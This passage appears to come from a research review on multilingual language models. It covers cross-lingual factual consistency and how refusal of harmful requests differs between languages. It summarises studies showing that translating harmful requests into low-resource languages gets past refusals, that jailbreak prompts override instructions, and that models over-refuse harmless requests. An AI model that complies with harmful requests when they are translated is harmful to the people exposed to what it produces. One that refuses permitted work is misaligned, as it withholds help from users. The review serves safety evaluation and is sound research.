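A more generous way to score the 13 answers is to take their union, counting a question as correct if any answer is right. By this count, a model that uses every test language scores 86.3% on CLIKE and 79.3% on ECLeKTic, 32 and 41 points above direct answering. However, 13 attempts in the question's own language reach 76.1% and 71.6%, so changing the language accounts for only about 10 of the 32 points and 8 of the 41.

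Lucky guesses inflate all of these figures. If a model has a chance p of guessing correctly on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct answer in n attempts is:

P(at least one correct) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model guesses independently and at random among four options, the chance that at least one of 13 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.75¹³, or 97.6%. Real guesses are less independent, because the model can favor the same wrong option in every language. If it made the same random guess in all 13 attempts at each question, it would get credit for only 25% of the questions.

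A model can also guess correctly far more often than it would by choosing options at random. In an early version of PolyFact, von Rad and colleagues found that a rule could score 70.0% by ignoring the question and picking whichever option was most often the correct answer elsewhere in the dataset. After they redrew the wrong options, the rule scored 29.2%. The rule would have worked equally well in every language, so a model using it could have looked consistent across languages as well as knowledgeable.

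If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer to an open-ended question, 13 independent attempts will include a right answer 49% of the time. With a 2% chance, the figure is 23%. Diskind and colleagues, for example, asked a model in Italian where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz got his law degree. Through English, it answered the University of Buenos Aires, but through Spanish it gave the right answer, the National University of La Plata. The model may have recalled a fact from Spanish text, but La Plata is among Argentina's largest universities, and a model that was guessing would probably name it in some of 13 attempts.

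Voting is fairer than the generous count because the model must commit to one answer. A model that guesses at random among four options scores 25% in a vote, however many attempts it makes. But a fact the model can recall in only one or two languages may lose to a wrong answer that comes up in many. Diskind and colleagues therefore tried a second prompt, which warned the model that the most common answer might be wrong and that some languages might be more reliable on the question. It scored 54.0% on ECLeKTic, against 53.4% for a majority vote, and did no better on CLIKE. Both scores are far below the 79.3% of the generous count, but it is unknown how much of that difference is knowledge lost in the vote and how much is lucky guesses.

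A vote across languages should also be compared with a vote over the same number of attempts in the question's own language. With 13 answers each, voting across chosen languages leads by 11 points on CLIKE (75.0% against 64.0%) and by 9 on ECLeKTic (59.3% against 50.6%). These leads are the best available estimate of what changing the language adds. The lead on ECLeKTic is about a fifth of the 43-point gain that the same 13 answers would show under the generous count.

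Consistency improved in a similar order. It rose by 6 points beyond the effect of accuracy when the model used every language, 4.3 points when it chose the language, and 1.7 points when it reasoned in the question's language.

### Training on the same questions in 12 languages

Instructions about language have to accompany every question, whereas training could change a model's behaviour permanently. Von Rad and colleagues compared four training methods on PolyFact's multiple-choice questions. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English text, and Qwen-2.5, which was trained on a more multilingual mix.

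Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the right answer in each language separately. DCO trains it to give the possible answers matching probabilities in every language. CM-Align uses the model's own behaviour in English as the example for the other languages. The researchers' own method is a version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers a question eight times in each of the 12 languages, and each set of 12 answers earns a reward:

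reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₂, plus 1 if all 12 answers are correct

Here r is 1 for the correct option, 0 for a wrong option and −0.5 for text that matches no option. Eleven correct answers and one wrong option earn 11 points, while 12 correct answers earn 13, so getting the last language right is worth twice as much as any other. The method compares all the answers to a fact with one another, so the model learns mainly from facts where its answers differ between languages.

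The table gives accuracy before training, in percent, and the change after each method, in percentage points. The KLAR figures are for free-form answers in the training languages and ten others. Global-MMLU's exam questions are harder.

| Model and method | PolyFact, high- / low-resource | PolyFact, right in all 12 languages | KLAR, trained / unseen languages | Global-MMLU, high- / low-resource |
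|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 before training | 46.7 / 37.5 | 1.7 | 24.6 / 13.3 | 47.9 / 35.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +4.1 / +3.7 | +0.1 | +1.3 / −0.3 | +0.1 / −1.1 |
| DCO | +0.9 / +2.0 | +4.7 | +6.3 / +4.0 | +0.7 / −0.6 |
| CM-Align | +3.1 / +1.1 | +2.6 | +11.8 / +8.9 | −0.4 / −1.5 |
| GRPO | +2.7 / +1.4 | +0.2 | +8.4 / +5.9 | +0.6 / −0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 before training | 54.2 / 42.3 | 5.3 | 47.7 / 35.8 | 68.6 / 50.1 |
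| Supervised fine-tuning | +6.9 / +5.8 | +3.4 | +2.8 / +4.1 | −1.3 / −2.9 |
| DCO | +5.2 / +5.8 | +6.5 | −0.6 / +0.1 | −0.4 / −0.5 |
| CM-Align | +2.9 / +1.8 | +1.6 | +5.6 / +3.2 | −2.0 / −3.2 |
| GRPO | +5.2 / +3.4 | +2.4 | +9.4 / +8.2 | −0.6 / −2.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning helped much more with the format used in training than with free answers. DCO raised the share of facts that Qwen got right in all 12 languages from 5.3% to 11.8%, but did not improve Qwen's free answers. CM-Align worked best for free answers in OLMo-2, which has strong English answers to copy, and GRPO worked best in Qwen. No method's gains carried over to Global-MMLU, where changes ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.7.

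The gains on KLAR are weaker evidence of recovered facts than they appear, because the researchers' error analysis found that most of GRPO's improvement came from fewer incoherent replies, such as random numbers, the word "what" or mixtures of languages. Von Rad and colleagues argue that GRPO narrows the gap between strong and weak languages, because OLMo-2's accuracy rose by 162% in Arabic (from 7.9% to 20.7%) and 107% in Japanese (from 8.1% to 16.8%), but by only 17% in English. However, English started at 62.9%, so it gained about 11 percentage points while Japanese gained about 9, and the gap between those two languages widened.

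Training can also reward a model for giving an English name where a native one exists, because the Wikidata training data often uses English names for people, companies and places in other languages too. Questions with names as answers make up 55% of KLAR, but 73% of the questions that OLMo-2 got wrong in Spanish only after GRPO training, and 76% of those in French.

More translated text did not help either. Before some of the training runs, von Rad and colleagues continued each model's pretraining on 235.5 million tokens of parallel text, mainly TED talks. This alone lowered KLAR accuracy in the trained languages by 7.5 points for OLMo-2 and 8.8 for Qwen, and every method they then applied did worse on KLAR than it did without the extra text. OLMo-2's multiple-choice scores on PolyFact barely moved, so they think the extra text disrupted how the model produces answers rather than erasing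 facts. Larger models may respond differently to all of these methods.

### Steering English answers towards another language

Some questions have several correct answers, and a model may prefer one in English and another in Bulgarian. For example, the chess champion Boris Spassky was a citizen of France as well as of the Soviet Union and later Russia. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, measured such preferences in four open models and six languages. The method was to ask each question ten times at each of two temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is) and to count how often each answer appeared. The Jensen–Shannon distance then compares the answer distributions P and Q from two languages:

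distance = √(½ · KL(P ‖ M) + ½ · KL(Q ‖ M)), where M = (P + Q) / 2

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is calculated from KL, is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 when they have no answer in common. If a model answered "France" in all ten English samples, but "France" five times and "Russia" five times in Bulgarian, the distance would be 0.56.

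The average distance ranged from 0.126 between Spanish and Swedish to 0.282 between Bulgarian and Korean. It was 0.125 for capitals, 0.397 for cities of origin and 0.405 for occupations. Part of the distance for occupations is probably due to chance, because two sets of ten samples from the same 50–50 distribution would differ by about 0.15 on average, and by more with more possible answers. Manev rules out sampling noise because the pattern was the same at both temperatures, but noise would appear at both.

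Manev then tried to make one of the models, Gemma 3 12B, answer English questions as it answers them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The simplest method was a prompt telling the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person from the country. Activation steering added a fixed vector at one layer while the model wrote its answer. The vector was the average difference between the model's activations for answers it preferred in the target language and those it preferred in English. The third method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), trained a small add-on to the weights so that the model would prefer the target-language answers. Manev trained one version on the factual questions and another on 50 questions about each country's customs.

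The table shows the distance between the English and target-language answers on new questions where the two had differed, with about 25 subjects per language. Lower values mean the answers are closer.

| Target language | No change | Persona prompt | Steering | DPO, factual questions | DPO, questions about customs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.583 | 0.490 | 0.504 | 0.501 | 0.522 |
| German | 0.524 | 0.396 | 0.436 | 0.458 | 0.439 |
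| Spanish | 0.466 | 0.411 | 0.436 | 0.462 | 0.428 |

Every method moved the English answers closer to the target, and the persona prompt moved them the most. None of the changes in Spanish was statistically significant. Steering needed a search over 48 layers and 15 strengths, and the best setting differed by language. On ordinary facts, where English needed no correction, steering did by far the most damage. In one configuration, the Bulgarian vector moved the answers further from the target on 182 subjects and closer to it on only 36. The persona prompt and DPO barely changed the answers on ordinary facts.

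Steering and DPO also failed to carry over to questions about customs. Manev wrote 50 such questions per country in English, each with one answer typical of English-speaking countries and one local answer. One question about Spain is whether dinner is at around seven or around ten. Gemma chose the local answer 32.7% of the time with no intervention, 33.3% with steering, 32.7% after DPO on the factual questions, and 86.0% with the persona prompt.

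Manev concludes that the model already has the local perspective and that the inconsistency is at least partly a problem of selecting among answers. But the persona prompt names the country, which the customs questions leave out. Even if a model has learned that Spaniards eat at ten o'clock, seven is still a reasonable answer to a question that doesn't mention Spain, so its default answer is not a failure of recall. Much of the prompt's success may come from supplying this context, which neither steering nor DPO stated in words. The distance to the target-language answers also doesn't measure accuracy, since it would fall even if an English answer moved towards a German mistake.

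## How refusal rates have differed between languages since 2023

In 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages than in English. The study examined deliberate misuse, but people who ask a harmful question in their own language without trying to evade a refusal can encounter the same weakness.

### MultiJail

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared how models respond to harmful questions in different languages. Its test set, MultiJail, has 315 questions covering 18 kinds of harm. Most come from a collection of harmful conversations published by Anthropic, and 15 come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated the questions into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

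Deng and colleagues put the unmodified questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate, and GPT-4 then labelled each one safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or incoherent). The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Language | Resource tier | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | high | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | high | 2.2% | 3.5% |
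| Italian | high | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Vietnamese | high | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | medium | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Korean | medium | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Thai | medium | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | low | 28.3% | 12.7% |
| Swahili | low | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Javanese | low | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Average, high-resource without English | | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Average, medium-resource | | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Average, low-resource | | 14.9% | 10.2% |

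ChatGPT gave two unsafe answers in English and 89 in Bengali, while GPT-4 gave three in English and 40 in Bengali. Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to receive harmful content as speakers of high-resource languages.

The resource tiers fit GPT-4 better than ChatGPT. GPT-4 did worse in each of the three low-resource languages than in any of the others. ChatGPT's average unsafe rate for low-resource languages depends heavily on Bengali. Without Bengali it would be 8.3%, below the medium-resource average. ChatGPT also had the same unsafe rate in Swahili as in Vietnamese, which has more than a hundred times as much text in Common Crawl.

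These figures differ from refusal rates because a safe answer may be a refusal or a harmless reply, and an invalid answer may be a failed attempt to comply. In Javanese, 13.3% of GPT-4's answers were invalid, so the unsafe share was 11.4% of all its answers but 13.2% of the intelligible ones. Invalid answers distort the results more in weaker models, which can look safe in a language because they can barely write it. Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model gave unsafe answers to only 1.3% of the Bengali questions, but 40.6% of its answers were invalid.

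The differences do not seem to come from chance or from the translations. When Deng and colleagues allowed ChatGPT's wording to vary and ran the test three times, its average unsafe rate outside English was 11.4%, compared with 10.2% in the main test, and the language tiers stayed in the same order. Replacing the human translations with Google's gave a rate of 11.2%.

Deng and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap by fine-tuning ChatGPT on 50 English examples and their translations into the nine languages. This cut the average unsafe rate from 10.2% to 4.0%. In a smaller test, they varied the share of the examples that dealt with harmful requests. Raising that share from 0% to 100% increased the rate of safe answers to harmful questions from 82.3% to 97.7%, but lowered average accuracy on two multilingual reasoning tests from 46.7% to 35.3%. The researchers suspect that the short refusals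 in the training examples partly caused the drop in accuracy.

### The safety institutes' joint exercise

Government safety institutes ran their own comparison in early 2025 and first published it that June. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which Singapore led with Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Union. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages, and translated more than 6,000 prompts into those nine. They report results for "Model A" and "Model B" without saying which is which.

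The full set has 699 prompts per language, with 148 on privacy and 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The other 251 test robustness to jailbreaking and contain text meant to make a model ignore its instructions, such as one to keep a password secret. Because some prompts are harmless, the main measure is acceptability, the share of answers that are both safe and relevant. Human annotators made the final judgments.

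Average acceptability was 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B, and no language fell more than about 10–15% below English. Both models were weakest on jailbreaking prompts, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In most languages, they did best on intellectual property. On privacy, English scored lower than the best other language, by about 8% for Model A and 14% for Model B.

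The institutes analysed their own languages separately, and not always with the same measures:

| Language | Comparison with English |
|---|---|
| French | Average acceptability differed by about 1 point. French was 6–8 points better on one set of privacy questions and 8–10 points worse on jailbreaking prompts. |
| Japanese | Jailbreaking prompts succeeded 63.7% of the time, against 26.3% in English, for one model, and 33% against 23% for the other. |
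| Korean | Of 127 jailbreaking cases where the answers differed in content, 98 succeeded only in Korean and 29 only in English. |
| Farsi | In 21 of 496 cases, the English answer was acceptable and the Farsi one was not. |
| Cantonese | Answers that were unacceptable only in Cantonese were about as common as answers that were unacceptable only in English. |
| Swahili | The two models' results differed by up to 31 points within a category. |

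Much of the gap seems to come from the jailbreaking prompts, which make up more than a third of the full set. The Farsi and Cantonese tests left them out and found small differences or none. One model gave acceptable answers to 44 of 48 privacy questions in Japanese and 43 in English. For harmful requests without jailbreaking, then, the two models were nearly as safe in several of these languages as in English. The Swahili results are less clear, because the institutes describe partial compliance and misunderstood prompts but don't give a separate count for requests without jailbreaking.

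Models often answered in a different language from the prompt. One model replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and entirely in Mandarin to 42%. One model answered more than 75% of Telugu prompts in English. Even when models replied in English, they did not always refuse requests they had refused when asked in English. Both models refused an English request for help with misusing a person's likeness, but when asked in Telugu, both replied in English and one complied.

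The exercise has other limits. The institutes based the results on one run per language, and a single annotator judged all the answers in Farsi, Cantonese and Telugu. In Korean, where four people reviewed answers, they often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading.

### Automatic graders and human annotators

Studies of refusal also rely on automatic graders, whose errors could create or hide a gap. The joint exercise compared a third model's verdicts with those of the human annotators. They differed more than 5% of the time in six languages:

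| Language | Disagreement between grader and annotators |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

These figures appear to combine disagreements over whether an answer was acceptable with disagreements over whether it was a refusal. In French, the grader and the annotator agreed on acceptability 97% of the time but disagreed about refusals on 8% of the plain requests. In Farsi, the grader recognised refusals only when they came at the start of the answer. The institutes note that refusals in Farsi, French, Japanese and Korean tend to be indirect, because a flat "no" would be impolite. A grader that looks for English-style refusals would undercount these, so the measured refusal gap would partly reflect differences in how refusals are phrased.

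Mistakes about acceptability matter more for safety. The most common was to accept an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. Japan's institute published full counts for 400 answers from each model:

| Japanese answers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable according to the grader | 41 | 11 |
| Unacceptable answers the grader missed | 40 | 19 |
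| Refusals according to annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals according to the grader | 67 | 150 |

The grader never rejected an answer that the annotators accepted, but it missed about half of the unacceptable ones. With the grader alone, the measured rate of unacceptable answers would have been 10.3% for Model 1 and 2.8% for Model 2, instead of 20.3% and 7.5%. If a grader is stricter in English than in Japanese, a gap between the two languages will look smaller than it is.

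Raw agreement hides this weakness, because most answers are acceptable and a grader that accepted everything would usually be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Model 1, the Japanese grader and annotators agreed on acceptability 90% of the time, but chance alone would produce 73.7% agreement, so kappa is 0.62. For Model 2, agreement was 95.3% but kappa was only 0.52. Deng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 between GPT-4 and human evaluators for ChatGPT's answers to 15 questions in 30 languages. However, both GPT-4 and the human evaluators read the answers in English translation, so if Google Translate softened or garbled a harmful answer, it would mislead both and leave kappa unchanged.

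Even the Japanese figures may make the grader look better than it is, because the annotators could see its verdicts while they worked. Japan's institute recommends hiding the verdicts from annotators in future.

### The 2026 retest and newer open-weight models

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, retested part of MultiJail on seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. Each of the four African languages makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl. The researchers kept only 47 questions that machine translation handled well, and labelled the answers by hand.

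Translation alone mostly failed to elicit harmful answers. DeepSeek-V3 was the only model to give harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The language of the question had a statistically significant effect on the type of answer (harmful, harmless or irrelevant), but not on whether the answer was harmful (p = 0.089).

Marx and Dunaiski interpret the retest as showing a steep fall since 2023, when, they write, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 83.49% of MultiJail's Swahili questions. But the researchers in the 2023 study got that figure after adding text designed to defeat the model's safety training. ChatGPT's rate on the plain Swahili questions was 7.94%, lower than DeepSeek-V3's 13.0% in the retest, so the retest doesn't show a fall for Swahili.

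With 47 questions, the retest could easily miss a modest gap in a single model. If a model were as unsafe in Swahili as GPT-4 was in 2023, it would give about three harmful answers. Even if all three questions got safe answers in English, a paired test would give p = 0.25. English had the lowest harmful rate in all seven models, which hints at a small remaining gap. The retest supports the claim that these models seldom answered such questions in any language tested, but it doesn't show that they are equally safe in every language. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, date from 2024 and early 2025.

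DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight model, and others still show a gap. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, ran the MultiJail questions on four of them, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

| Unsafe answers | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Arabic | Korean | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.9% | 12.7% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 12.7% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 3.2% | 6.0% | 3.2% |
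| Gemma-3-27B | 5.4% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.7% | 3.5% | 7.9% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 6.7% |

Llama-3.3-70B was about twice as likely to give an unsafe answer in Vietnamese or Arabic as in English. The other three models had no consistent gap, and Qwen2.5-72B was safer in four of the five languages than in English. The table includes no languages that are low-resource by MultiJail's criteria, the group in which GPT-4 did worst in 2023.

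### Harmless requests refused

Yoon and colleagues also tested the same four models for over-refusal, using sets of questions that sound dangerous but are not, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. GPT-4o translated 100 questions from each set. The table gives refusal rates on two of the sets, averaged over the four models.

| Language | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10.5% | 1.5% |
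| Chinese | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| French | 11.0% | 5.5% |
| Vietnamese | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| Arabic | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Korean | 9.0% | 2.5% |
| Thai | 11.8% | 4.5% |
| Ukrainian | 10.5% | 8.0% |

On XSTest, the average refusal rate for the seven other languages was less than a point above English. On OR-Bench, it was about three points above English, and every other language had more refusals. In the joint exercise, one model often refused harmless questions about intellectual property in Farsi and was more cautious than in English.

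Over-refusal is only the visible part of what safety training may cost. A model can also comply but give a vaguer answer. To capture both, Yoon and colleagues compared each model with a copy that others had modified to refuse far less. GPT-5-mini read both answers to a harmless question and chose the more helpful. The "Safety Cost" in a language is the share of comparisons that the modified copy wins, with ties counting as half, so 50% means that neither is better overall. These are the averages over the three sets of harmless questions:

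| Model | English | Average of five other languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently has greater drawbacks for people who use other languages than for English speakers. Their results support this for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, but Llama-3.3 shows almost no difference and Qwen3 shows the reverse. They attribute Qwen3's result to safety training that has less effect outside English, and so has smaller drawbacks there.

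Even for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3, "cost" is misleading, because the grader preferred the original model's answers to the modified copy's in most comparisons in every language. Gemma-3's original answers had a larger lead in English than in other languages. Safety training might reduce helpfulness more in the other languages, or the modification might have damaged the copy's English answers more.

Some checks favour the first explanation. On ordinary, non-sensitive requests, the difference fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5, so the modification did little general damage to English. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, differences of 13.3 and 8.0 points remained. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the grader fairly well, with a kappa of 0.63 to 0.66. However, these checks do not rule out damage specific to sensitive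 questions.

To avoid using a modified copy, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one with English safety examples and one without. The version without them won 57.9% of comparisons in English and 41.6% on average in the other languages. English safety training thus reduced helpfulness more in English than in the other languages, the opposite of the paper's main finding. The experiment covers only the Qwen3 family, so the evidence for a larger loss outside English in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 still depends on the modified copies.

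Over-refusal can also distort tests of knowledge that count refusals as wrong answers. Gemma-3-27B refused one of the 100 OR-Bench questions in English and ten in Ukrainian. On a test made up of such questions, it could score up to nine points lower in Ukrainian even if it knew the same facts in both languages. On XSTest, it refused 15 questions in English and 11 in Korean, so refusals would lower its English score more. The effect should be small for questions about capitals or singers, which rarely sound dangerous, and is likely to be largest for questions about weapons, drugs or disease.

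## Why refusal carries over unevenly from English

Developers write most safety examples in English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in Swahili is usually applying what it learned from another language. It has to interpret the request, identify it as harmful, and produce a refusal. Each of these steps can fail in a language with little training text.

A model that misunderstands a request may answer a different question or write something incoherent, as GPT-4 sometimes did in Javanese. A model can also understand the words but not connect them with harm, because the warnings and news reports that make the connection in English are rare in the other language. Finally, it can recognize the harm and answer anyway. Safety training may have taught it to refuse only when the internal sign of harm is as strong as it usually is in English, or the model may have had too little training in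 writing refusals in the other language.

As with missing facts, the score alone does not show whether the model misunderstood the request or detected the harm but did not refuse. More training text in the language would help with misunderstanding, while the second problem may need only a small adjustment to the model.

### Refusal by resource tier

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) extended PolyRefuse, a set of machine-translated harmful and harmless requests, to 23 languages. They gave three open models 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which responses were refusals.

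| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.8% |

The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The gap is much wider than in the commercial models that Marx and Dunaiski retested, but the three models with this wider gap are small and date from 2024.

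The models also refused more harmless requests in low-resource languages, about 10% compared with 1% in high-resource ones, so they were worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In Yoruba, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones. Resource tier explains only part of the variation. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, and 79.7% in Arabic, a medium-resource one.

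The refusal rates for low-resource languages are probably slightly too high. Human annotators checked 600 low-resource answers and disagreed with GPT-4o-mini on 45. In 32 of those, GPT-4o-mini had counted the answer as a refusal and the annotators had not. However, as on MultiJail, an answer that isn't a refusal is not necessarily harmful.

### Whether the model registers the harm

Two 2025 papers, *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* and *The Hidden Space of Safety*, attribute the unevenness to the second step. According to Aziz and colleagues' summary, a model understands lower-resource languages less well, so its activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap and give it no clear signal for when to refuse.

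To test this, Aziz and colleagues computed two averages of each model's activations in the ten high-resource languages, one for harmful requests and one for harmless requests. A new request's harmfulness score is its position along the line from the harmless average to the harmful one. They then scored requests in the other languages, which they had not used to draw the line. The AUROC of these scores was above 0.85 in most languages and far above the chance level of 0.5 in all of them. The scores separated harmful from harmless requests even in languages where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful ones.

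Harmful requests nevertheless scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Aziz and colleagues tried to correct for this with a classifier that used the high-resource data plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When it classified a request as harmful, they strengthened the harm signal while the model answered. Across the six low-resource languages, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

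The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had judged harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly judged harmful but the model still did not refuse, even with a stronger signal. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of harmful requests, yet Qwen failed to refuse 52.1% of all harmful requests despite the stronger signal. That looks like a failure to act on the harm, or to write a refusal in Amharic.

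The paper's title is stronger than these results support. A lower harmfulness score is itself a weaker representation of harm, and the paper concludes only that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures. The test was also fairly easy, because the harmless requests were ordinary instructions rather than requests that merely sound dangerous. A model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones by recognising a few words, such as a loanword for "bomb", without understanding the request. On a benchmark of Indonesian languages, the classifiers did worst on privacy, misinformation and other subjects where the wording is a weaker clue to harm.

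The results also do not rule out that the models misunderstood the requests. On Global-MMLU's exam questions, where guessing gives 25%, Qwen scored 26–28% and Gemma 23–29% in the four low-resource languages available. Exam questions are harder to follow than most requests, but these scores suggest that the models understood little. Aziz and colleagues report that their adjustment did not lower the scores, but scores this close to chance had little room to fall, so it is still unclear whether the adjustment harms general ability.

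### One refusal signal or several

*Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* also claimed that a refusal signal computed from any language in which the model reliably refuses affects refusal in all the others. Of its 14 languages, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5-14B.

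The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova strengthened the English refusal signal. The separation score ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the activations for harmful and harmless requests form two distinct groups.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | Separation score | Answered with a stronger English signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
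| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Ivanova also measured what share of the refusals in one language depended on the signal computed from another. By her published rates, the English signal accounted for more than 80% of refusals in each of the four languages she tested this way. The Belarusian signal accounted for more than half in each language except Bashkir, where it accounted for 13%. The Bashkir and Tajik signals accounted for almost no refusals in either language.

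Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik signals do not reliably affect refusal in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, whose signal accounted for about 30% of English refusals and 63% of Belarusian ones. The results in Bashkir and Tajik are also shaky, because the model refused only 12% and 8% of harmful requests in those languages to begin with.

This asymmetry could arise even if the model uses the same refusal signal in every language. Researchers estimate the signal from the difference between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests. If the model barely separates the two in Tajik, the Tajik estimate will be mostly noise, but the English estimate can still affect the model's responses in Tajik, as it did here. Ivanova also found that the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one in layers after the one she tested, and the Tajik signal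 in layers before it, so a comparison at one layer could miss a signal that the languages share.

Her separation scores seem to support the earlier view that the model fails to register harm, but the AUROC figures count against it. The separation score depends on every difference between activations, including differences in topic unrelated to harm, while AUROC depends only on position along one line. A faint signal could therefore give a high AUROC and a low separation score. That fits the lower harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found, though Yoruba is the only low-resource language in both studies.

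A weak signal is only part of the explanation, because the model still answered about four in ten harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik with the English signal strengthened. Some of these answers may be misunderstandings. Ivanova relied on machine translation, which she checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and she was least confident in the Bashkir.

### Refusal in a mixture-of-experts model

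Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, looked for where the languages diverge. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so in most layers each token passes through only six of 128 sub-networks, called experts.

One study used harmful requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, each paired with a closely matched harmless one. The matched requests are a better control than ordinary instructions because a model cannot tell the two requests in a pair apart by topic alone. In the middle layers, the harm signals in English and the Indian languages pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of about 0.90. The English signal was at least 1.5 times as strong as the signal in any Indian language.

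The change in activations that accompanies a refusal came later, mainly in the last layers, and its direction was almost unrelated to that of the harm signal. The model therefore seems to register harm and produce refusals through separate processes. When Kompella and Mahajan strengthened the harm signal throughout the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. So the harm signal can cause a refusal, but it was often too weak to do so in the Indian languages.

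The experts may explain why the last step varies by language. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely associated with harmful requests. In the middle of the model, the English list shared five to seven experts with the list for each Indian language. At the last layer, it shared none to two, about as many as expected by chance. A model that learned to refuse in English through one set of experts might therefore use a different, less well-trained set in Hindi. Models recall facts in a similar way, finding them through a largely shared representation and then switching to the language of the answer.

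Kompella and Mahajan call this a candidate mechanism because they did not test whether the change of experts causes the failures. The same pattern appeared in a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. But they ran that model without reasoning, so the finding that refusal builds up as the model writes comes only from Sarvam-30B.

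### English-only and multilingual refusal training

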